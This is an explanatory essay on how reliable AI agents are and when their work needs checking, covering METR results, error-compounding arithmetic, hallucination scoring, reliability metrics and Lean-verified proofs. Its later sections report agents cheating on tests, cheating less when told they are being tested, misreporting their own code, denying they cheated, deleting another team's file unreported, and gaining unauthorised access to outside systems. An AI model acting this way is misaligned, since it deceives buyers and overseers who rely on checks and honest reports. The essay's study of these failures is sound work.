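Work is hardest to measure when experts struggle to define success. METR included tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues studied abilities relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

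According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the AI-written designs useful, but METR also graded recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, but they can both be true if METR's bar is lower than "useful". For example, the bar might mark a competent attempt, while a useful design is one METR would run. The grades are better evidence about progress because they compare two years on one scale. Still, "borderline" is a poor grade for someone who wants a finished design without having to review it.

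A test with a fixed pass mark can also hide steady improvement. The essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a researcher who asks each new model for an experiment and always finds that the result needs major changes. The researcher may feel that nothing has improved, even if every generation came closer to being good enough. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

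Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test it had already run on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, developed LMCA because people may want AI's help with questions that no experiment can settle soon, such as how to plan for more powerful AI.

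Nobody has an answer key for such questions, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) proposes grading the arguments and leaving the conclusions open. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, can still often agree that a particular objection to it is important. They agree more easily when they can see the objection alongside the arguments others have already made.

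According to Epoch AI, the dataset has 560 short texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs. The experts gave 2,140 ratings, at least one for each argument, so more than half of the arguments have only one. For those, the "right" answer is one expert's opinion, which no rater could match perfectly. But this noise should also lower human raters' scores, so it doesn't easily explain why models did worse than people.

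METR saw similar weaknesses in software and research work. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult ones. On an open-ended research task, it prioritised the wrong measures of success and the wrong information. METR (2026) later called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that verdict to tasks with verifiable results.

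### Why the failure rates differ so much

One reason is how the testers count. Epoch gives partial credit for each item on a rubric, while the Remote Labor Index passes or fails the whole project. Suppose a project has n separate requirements, an agent meets each one with probability q, and success on one doesn't affect the others. The chance P that the agent meets them all is then

**P = qⁿ**

An agent that meets 65% of a rubric's requirements, as the leading agents in Epoch's results do, would complete a ten-requirement task flawlessly only about once in 74 attempts.

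The formula also helps explain the sudden rise on the Remote Labor Index. The last column below is calculated backwards from the automation rate, assuming every project has 20 equally difficult requirements. The number 20 is only an illustration.

| Date | Projects passed | Requirements met, if each project has 20 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 83% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 91% |

On these assumptions, the error rate per requirement roughly halved, from about 17% to 9%, while the share of acceptable projects rose more than sixfold. The real requirements are not independent, because an agent that can't operate the design software will fail several at once. Even so, all-or-nothing grading makes models look nearly useless for a long time and then seem to improve very fast. It is also the right grading for a buyer who plans to use the work without checking it.

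Task length predicts failure less well in freelance work than in programming. On METR's programming tasks, models fail more often as the work takes people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in freelance projects, but success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer. Agents still can't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, while current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Keeping jobs short is therefore not enough to make an assistant safe to leave unsupervised.

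The clarity of the standard seems to matter more. Models do best when someone can state in advance what a correct result looks like, probably because a clear standard gives the agent a target and lets companies use reinforcement learning, with an automatic check to reward good attempts. Neither advantage is available when the client's standard is "in our style" and consists of a folder of examples. If this explanation is right, failures in office work are concentrated in the tasks that are hardest to train for, so they may persist after coding errors have become rare.

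### Why models invent facts

Assistants can get factual questions wrong, even though these usually have one requirement and a clear standard and so should be easier than a freelance project. A model without the right date or citation may produce a false one that is specific and plausible, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to both pretraining and the way developers grade models afterwards.

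Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining relates writing true statements to recognising them. A pretrained model assigns a probability to any piece of text. If it produced only true statements, it would give false ones almost no probability, so one could use its probabilities to tell the two apart. A model whose probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones will therefore produce some false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice the error rate it would have when sorting statements.

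Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but no pattern connects a stranger's name to a birthday, so a model can know that date only if it learned it from the training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. From this, Kalai and colleagues conclude that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

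Later training could still teach a model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who choose the model with the highest score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses, much as students learn to fill in every blank on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

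Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and penalise errors to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a required confidence of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and at 75% it costs three.

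Alongside the paper, OpenAI published results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for models. The results show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The last three rows convert them to scores per 100 questions, first with no penalty and then with each of the two penalties.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
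| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with one point off for each error | −4 | −51 |
| Score with three points off for each error | −56 | −201 |

With no penalty, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Both models are now more than a year old and the questions are unusually hard, so the percentages don't show how often a current assistant invents facts. But even the more cautious model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Its score was negative under either penalty, so it would have done better by answering none of them.

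Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination need not be permanent, although their theory is sometimes taken as proof that it is. They say this because their lower limit applies to pretrained models, and a finished system can decline to answer or look the fact up. But they think a few special hallucination tests won't change much while the best-known benchmarks continue to reward guessing.

The same incentive may operate in office work, although their proof doesn't cover it. If graders reward only work that looks complete, a fake picture of a bathroom has some chance of passing, while a note admitting that the 3D model is unfinished has none. But the note would be far more useful to a client, who would know which part of the work to check.

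## How reliable must a system be to work without a person checking?

Whether a person has to check a system's work depends on its error rate, but also on how many steps the job takes, whether the system repairs its own mistakes, how much harm an uncaught mistake would do, and how much effort it takes to look for one.

Long jobs seem to rule out unsupervised use because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any single mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 10-step job correctly about 82% of the time and a 50-step job only about 36% of the time. This is the same formula used earlier for a project with many requirements, P = pⁿ, where P is the chance of completing the job correctly, p is the chance of getting any one step right, and n is the number of steps.

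Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*, quotes a popular version of the argument that errors compound, from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that a 1% error rate "compounds like compound interest" over 5,000 steps, until a correct answer is a matter of luck. The odds are even worse than luck suggests: if each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing all 5,000 without a mistake is less than one in a billion trillion.

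The same arithmetic can support optimism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find the longest job that an agent completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that is right on 98% of steps can manage 34 steps, rising to 69 at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the length of job the agent can handle, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

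### What the formula leaves out

Both readings assume that a mistake on one step doesn't change the odds of a mistake on the next, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they added, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100.

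One mistake can lead to others, which makes long jobs harder than the formula implies. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering mostly did not. GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn.

The second assumption matters more, because agents do correct mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may run the program, read the error message and fix the line. Suppose the agent with 98% accuracy repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do damage. Only 0.2% of its steps then leave a lasting error, and its success rate on a 50-step job rises from 36% to 90%.

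*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which repairs take time, using illustrative numbers. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance at each step of repairing an existing error, about 60% survive, even though the agent is just as error-prone.

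Real agents are much more likely to repair a mistake if it triggers an error message. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world. Every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, though often after much trial and error. When no error prompted them, the agents skipped stages of longer plans and overlooked details in earlier instructions.

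Wang and colleagues describe a silent failure of this kind. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from public collections. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents that did respond often changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem recurred in another form. These figures do not show how often agents recover, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded. The researchers used Claude to label the runs and report no human check of its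 labels.

For long jobs, then, the error rate that matters is the rate of mistakes the agent doesn't fix, and a disproportionate share of those mistakes give no sign that anything went wrong.

### When skipping the check pays

A buyer has to weigh the errors that remain against the cost of finding them. Let e be the share of finished jobs that contain an error, L the loss when an error takes effect, C the cost of checking one job, and s the share of errors that the check catches. Checking prevents an average loss of e × s × L per job, so skipping it is cheaper when

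**e × s × L < C**

or, put as a limit on the error rate, when e is below C / (s × L). Factories have long used a version of this rule to decide whether to inspect incoming parts.

Suppose a check costs $20 and catches every error, and an error costs $1,000. Checking then saves money only if the error rate is above 2%. At an error rate of 1%, the buyer would spend $2,000 checking 100 jobs to prevent a single $1,000 loss. At 5%, the same $2,000 would prevent $5,000 in losses.

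If the check catches only half the errors, the limit rises to 4%, because a weaker check is worth less money. The higher limit doesn't make the work any safer. At a 4% error rate, the buyer loses an average of $40 a job, either to mistakes alone or to the check and the mistakes it misses. If the agent saves less than that, the buyer shouldn't use it for the job.

The loss per error varies far more between jobs than the cost of a check does. The table keeps the check at $20.

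| Loss per error | Highest error rate at which skipping pays, if the check catches everything | The same, if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 40% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 2% | 4% |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $2 million | 0.001% | 0.002% |

An agent that gets 1% of jobs wrong could sort customer requests alone if a misfiled request costs $50 of a colleague's time. It should not pay suppliers alone if a wrong payment loses $20,000, because skipping a $20 check would cost an average of $200 per payment.

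The error rate also varies by job. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. All four copied fixed fields out of fund documents without error. One of them averaged 93% across all the work, but only 32% when it had to reconcile an account balance with a list of transactions. A demonstration of the copying job would not have revealed this weakness. Of the 72 combinations of model, job and set-up tested, 57 produced a perfect result at least once, but only 32 met a standard for real use that included 99% accuracy and the same output every time.

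The condition leaves out the cost of redoing the work after an error is caught, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes in its model. If redoing the work costs $100, a caught error saves $900 rather than $1,000, and the limit in the example rises from 2% to 2.2%. More seriously, L is an average, and a few disasters can dominate it. A company that has never suffered the worst error will probably set L too low. Errors may also come in batches. An agent that misreads one invoice from a supplier may misread all of that supplier's invoices, and nobody will find out until the losses have built up.

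### How much to check, and how to stop

Reviewers can also choose how hard to look for errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error if there is one. Fixing it takes 10 minutes, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Looking saves time only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate should spend less time checking a more accurate model's work. As a result, the reviewer lets errors through in 0.85% of jobs whether the model errs in 5% of them or 20%. A better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer can stop checking. An office could therefore see the same number of mistakes reach its customers year after year while its models improved a great deal.

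Trusting a model too much saves checking time, but the errors that get through can outweigh the savings. In Lijo's example, the true error rate is above 8.5%. A reviewer who believes it is a tenth of that saves about 12 minutes of work on each job, but the extra missed errors result in a net loss of 33 minutes compared with careful checking. A reviewer who thinks the rate is ten times too high wastes only 7 minutes. Lijo tested a version of this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each short brief. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it missed none. People may behave differently, though they face the same temptation to check less.

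A buyer must know a system's error rate before they can safely stop checking its work, and measuring that rate takes a lot of checking. If a run of jobs contains no errors, the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3 divided by the number of jobs. Showing that the rate is below 0.85% therefore takes 352 checked jobs in a row without an error. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and below 0.001% about 300,000. A single error raises the number required, and a new version of the model may make the earlier results invalid. A company with a few hundred varied jobs a year can't gather evidence on that scale, however good the agent is.

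Human checks are also less reliable than the word "supervised" suggests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so as a system's errors become rarer, catching each one can become harder and more expensive. If a reviewer catches half the errors of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the supervised process still gets 1 job in 200 wrong. Unsupervised use should be compared with this remaining error rate, which companies seldom measure.

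### Reliability as engineers measure it

The cost condition uses only an average error rate. But two agents with the same average can be very different to work with if one always fails on the same kind of job and the other fails at random.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) set out to measure that difference. They looked at how the aviation, nuclear power and car industries judge safety-critical equipment, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve measures for AI agents.

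| Dimension | What it asks | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Made tools fail at random, changed data formats, reworded the instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Asked it after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
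| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Had another model search the records for violations |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

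For each task, the main consistency score is

**(2p − 1)²**

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes in five runs score 1. Four in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because its behaviour is perfectly repeatable. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Two agents can both be right 80% of the time but differ in consistency. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency, and a buyer can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. The other succeeds four times in five on every task, so it scores 0.36, and no choice of tasks makes it safe to use unsupervised.

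Some published scores are out of date. An early version of the formula understated consistency by giving zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, and the team's first announcement used it to report consistency between 30% and 75%. The corrected scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87. The new formula slightly overstates consistency. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.2 rather than zero, because five tosses often come out lopsided.

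### What improved and what didn't

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and very little on GAIA's open-ended questions, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Calibration improved most clearly. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Older models were badly overconfident. Anthropic's recent models have improved the most, but most models are still overconfident on the airline tasks. The newest models also broke rules far less often, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

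Consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task, so its runs differ more. The agents handled failing tools well, but several lost accuracy when a user reworded the request.

The other weak point was telling likely successes from likely failures, which researchers call discrimination. The score is in effect the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker is right 80% of the time and follows the rules in 99% of its runs, but it scores 0.54 on discrimination. Even a well-calibrated agent can have this problem. If it is right on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one, its confidence doesn't help a person decide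 which results to check.

Good discrimination would let a buyer check only the doubtful results. In Ahuja's tests, reviewers had to check all the output of a tool that gave no confidence. When Ahuja required the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence, reviewers could skip about half of the output, and the errors they missed stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 cases. But when the models summarised real company filings, their confidence scored only 0.52 for discrimination, so reviewers would have had no good reason to check one claim rather than another.

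The finding that reliability lags accuracy depends partly on how improvement is measured. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent is right 17% of the time and has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable agent is right 75% of the time and scores 0.87. The raw gain is much larger for accuracy than for reliability, but the two gains are much closer when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

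The consistency score also favours bad agents. The agent that is right 17% of the time scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because it fails so consistently. As a very inaccurate model improves, its consistency should fall for a while even if nothing has gone wrong. These flaws do not excuse the agents' poor discrimination scores, which are stronger evidence against letting them work unsupervised.

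### Three to five nines

If an agent were right often enough, it would not matter whether its rare failures were predictable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that current agents are nowhere near that accurate. In *New Paper*, which announces the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at "3-5 'nines'", meaning 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They do not think agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

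They offer these figures as a judgement and do not derive them, but the cost condition suggests where they apply. If a perfect check costs $20, 99.9% is the right requirement when an error costs $20,000, and 99.999% when it costs $2 million. Errors can be that expensive in large payments or control of an industrial plant. They cost far less in sorting customer requests, so a sceptic who demands 99.999% there is asking for far more than the job needs. Where the standard does apply, it is severe, because an agent would need to get 99.998% of its steps right to complete a 50-step job correctly 99.9% of the time without repairing any mistakes.

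They base their forecast on the expectation that each nine will be about as hard to gain as the one before. They reasonably reject a straight-line extrapolation of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years. But reliability would not plateau just because each nine was equally hard to gain. If each tenfold cut in errors took two years, an agent that is 90% accurate today would reach 99.9% in four years and 99.999% in eight. The forecast therefore depends on how long each nine takes, which we can't tell from their data.

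In any case, the benchmarks are too small to show that an agent meets the standard. If an agent succeeded in all 130 attempts at the airline tasks (five runs of 26 tasks), that would show only that its failure rate was probably below 2.3%, and repeated attempts at the same few tasks are weaker evidence than attempts at 130 different ones. A perfect score on GAIA's 825 attempts could lower that limit to about 0.4%, which is still too high to demonstrate even 99.9% reliability.

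Rabanser and colleagues call their findings tentative and list several limits. They used two benchmarks, which cover little of what agents do at work. They ran each benchmark with one set-up of tools and instructions, and another might have produced different results. They have not yet tested the products that many programmers use, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also switched off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

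The results stop at Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) provides limited evidence about later models. It gave agents three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of tasks, if GPT-6 Astra solved a task once, it solved it all three times. On another group, 11 of 13 agents did not solve a single task on all three attempts. Repeating those tasks hardly helped, so the agents were failing consistently.

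The largest gap is the lack of a human baseline. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, so they would probably fall short of 99.9% on that test too. But nobody has tested people on the same twelve measures, asking them to repeat a task five times, answer reworded versions and rate their own confidence. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a consistency score of 0.85 is better or worse than a competent clerk's. Employers don't usually demand 99.9% reliability from a clerk working alone. Where mistakes are expensive, they add a second signature, a spending limit or an audit, and they could use the same safeguards for an agent.

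## When can a system's errors be caught without a person?

An agent that is usually wrong can still work alone if a program reliably rejects its bad answers. The agent keeps trying until an attempt passes the program's check. This is the main reply to the argument that AI systems make too many errors to work unsupervised.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and the check accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

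**1 − (1 − p)^k**

The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the agent delivers a right answer about 89% of the time. With 21 attempts, it does so more than 99% of the time.

In the remaining 11% of cases the buyer gets no answer. This is much better than a wrong answer, because the buyer knows which jobs to give to a person. None of the delivered work contains an error, so under the cost condition in the previous section, paying someone to check it is never worthwhile, however expensive an error would be.

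Real attempts are rarely independent, because agents fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time on half its jobs and never on the other half, its average success rate is 20%, and ten attempts at each job will complete only about half of them. Retrying is then less useful but still safe, because the check rejects the failures.

With a flawed check, retrying stops being safe. If the check accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

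**(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)**

| Wrong answers the check accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the agent is right 20% of the time | The same, if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

The worse an agent is, the better the check has to be, because each wrong answer is another chance for the check to let one through. The weaker agent produces four wrong answers for every right one, and retrying multiplies those chances. If the check accepts 5% of wrong answers, a single attempt leaves the buyer with a wrong answer on 4% of jobs. If the agent may try up to ten times, it delivers a right answer on 78% of jobs, a wrong answer on 16%, and nothing on 6%.

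### A proof of 13 million lines

Mathematics has a nearly perfect check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its core program accepts a step only if it follows logically from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from results the program has already checked.

In August 2026, Anthropic used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. The version published in 1995 was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

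Dozens of agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. If each intermediate theorem had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%. The agents could be far less reliable than that because Lean rejected the steps that failed.

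The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. A line of code contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of the output must have been reasoning and discarded work. The extra output only added to the computing bill.

Claude Fable 5.1 did none of Epoch AI's office tasks to an employee's standard. A model of about the same ability could still produce a correct proof of this size, largely because Lean caught its errors. Models may also be better at mathematics than at office work, since companies can train them on tasks that can be checked automatically.

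The run still needed some human management. Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't detect that a project has stalled, and in early attempts the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic's team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, and the agents used the map to choose what to prove next.

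The agents also had a route to follow, a published simplification of Wiles's argument. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. This weakens the case for taking the proof as a sign of mathematical originality, but it matters less for checking, because Lean would apply the same rules to a new theorem.

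### What Lean leaves for people to check

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches what people meant. If the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem had covered only n = 4, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a case Fermat himself proved. If it had included two contradictory conditions, Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

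A proof can also assume what it should prove, through an extra axiom or a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unproved step for now. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof contains no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the proof's main statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

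Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case for this last human check. Its statement fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Nobody has to read the definitions of the more advanced objects used in the proof, because a bad definition there couldn't make Lean accept a false final result. For a theorem about a more complicated object, a mathematician would also have to check that object's definition.

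Most buyers can't write down what they want so precisely. Nobody has formally specified Epoch's graphic style, for example, so a program can't check whether a chart follows it. A program can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, but this doesn't show that the supplier delivered the goods. Checks in ordinary work tend to cover only part of what the buyer wants, so an agent can pass them without doing the job.

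### Passing the test without doing the work

Software tests are the most common automatic check on agents, but an agent can pass them by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed in METR's tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often it happens. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

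| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. An automatic check that measured only free space would have passed the work.

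The margins of error are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although Faisal notes that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Neither point could explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. How much a buyer can trust a passed test therefore depends heavily on the model, and the drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can reduce cheating.

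A model that rarely cheats on a public test may cheat more often elsewhere. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice told the model in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 the same thing lowered its rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can also recognise a test without being told, it will cheat less on public tests than it does at work. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

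The measured rate of cheating also depends on which scenarios are tested. On a wider set of environments, peralice found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%, whereas Gray Swan found the two models tied. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat on a particular company's tests.

Rejecting one agent's cheat doesn't necessarily stop others from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% cheated even if an AI reviewer had rejected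 it.

This undermines the arithmetic of retrying, which assumes that f, the chance that a wrong answer passes the check, stays fixed. Agents that learn from one another's submissions can concentrate on the kind of wrong answer that passes, and f then rises with each attempt. The Fermat agents also shared their work, but the obvious cheats in Lean are placeholders and extra axioms, and a program can list all of them.

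### Models and people as reviewers

Where no mechanical check exists, a company can have a second model review the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same errors. Suppose each model misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If the second model misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, both will miss 6%. Models trained on largely the same web text could plausibly miss many of the same errors.

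An AI reviewer can approve a lot of bad work. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. Even if it passed every project that people approved, nearly two-thirds of the projects it passed were unacceptable. The judge may share some of GPT-5.5's blind spots, but it was also poor at operating the design software, so we can't tell from the study how much each problem contributed.

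An AI search can also miss the records that most need a review. Anthropic used agents to search roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for METR. A second, much broader scan covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, far more than people could read, so automated review is useful even though it misses some incidents.

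Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people also miss errors when they review logs of an agent's steps. An agent's own account of its work can make errors easier to miss. When peralice skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Claude Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed at first to have a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

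Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

These weaknesses also affect measurements of cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating that its automatic review found in older test records. That removes false alarms but can't recover cases the automatic review missed, so the agency's counts are probably too low. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for comparing models but doesn't help a company whose tests contain a loophole nobody knows about.

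### When the harm comes before the check

A failed proof does no damage, which is why the Fermat agents could fail so often. An agent that works on live systems can do harm during an attempt, and rejecting its final answer won't undo the harm. Some of this harm happens because the agent is wrong about the facts. In other cases, the agent takes an action that its instructions forbid or that goes well beyond the task.

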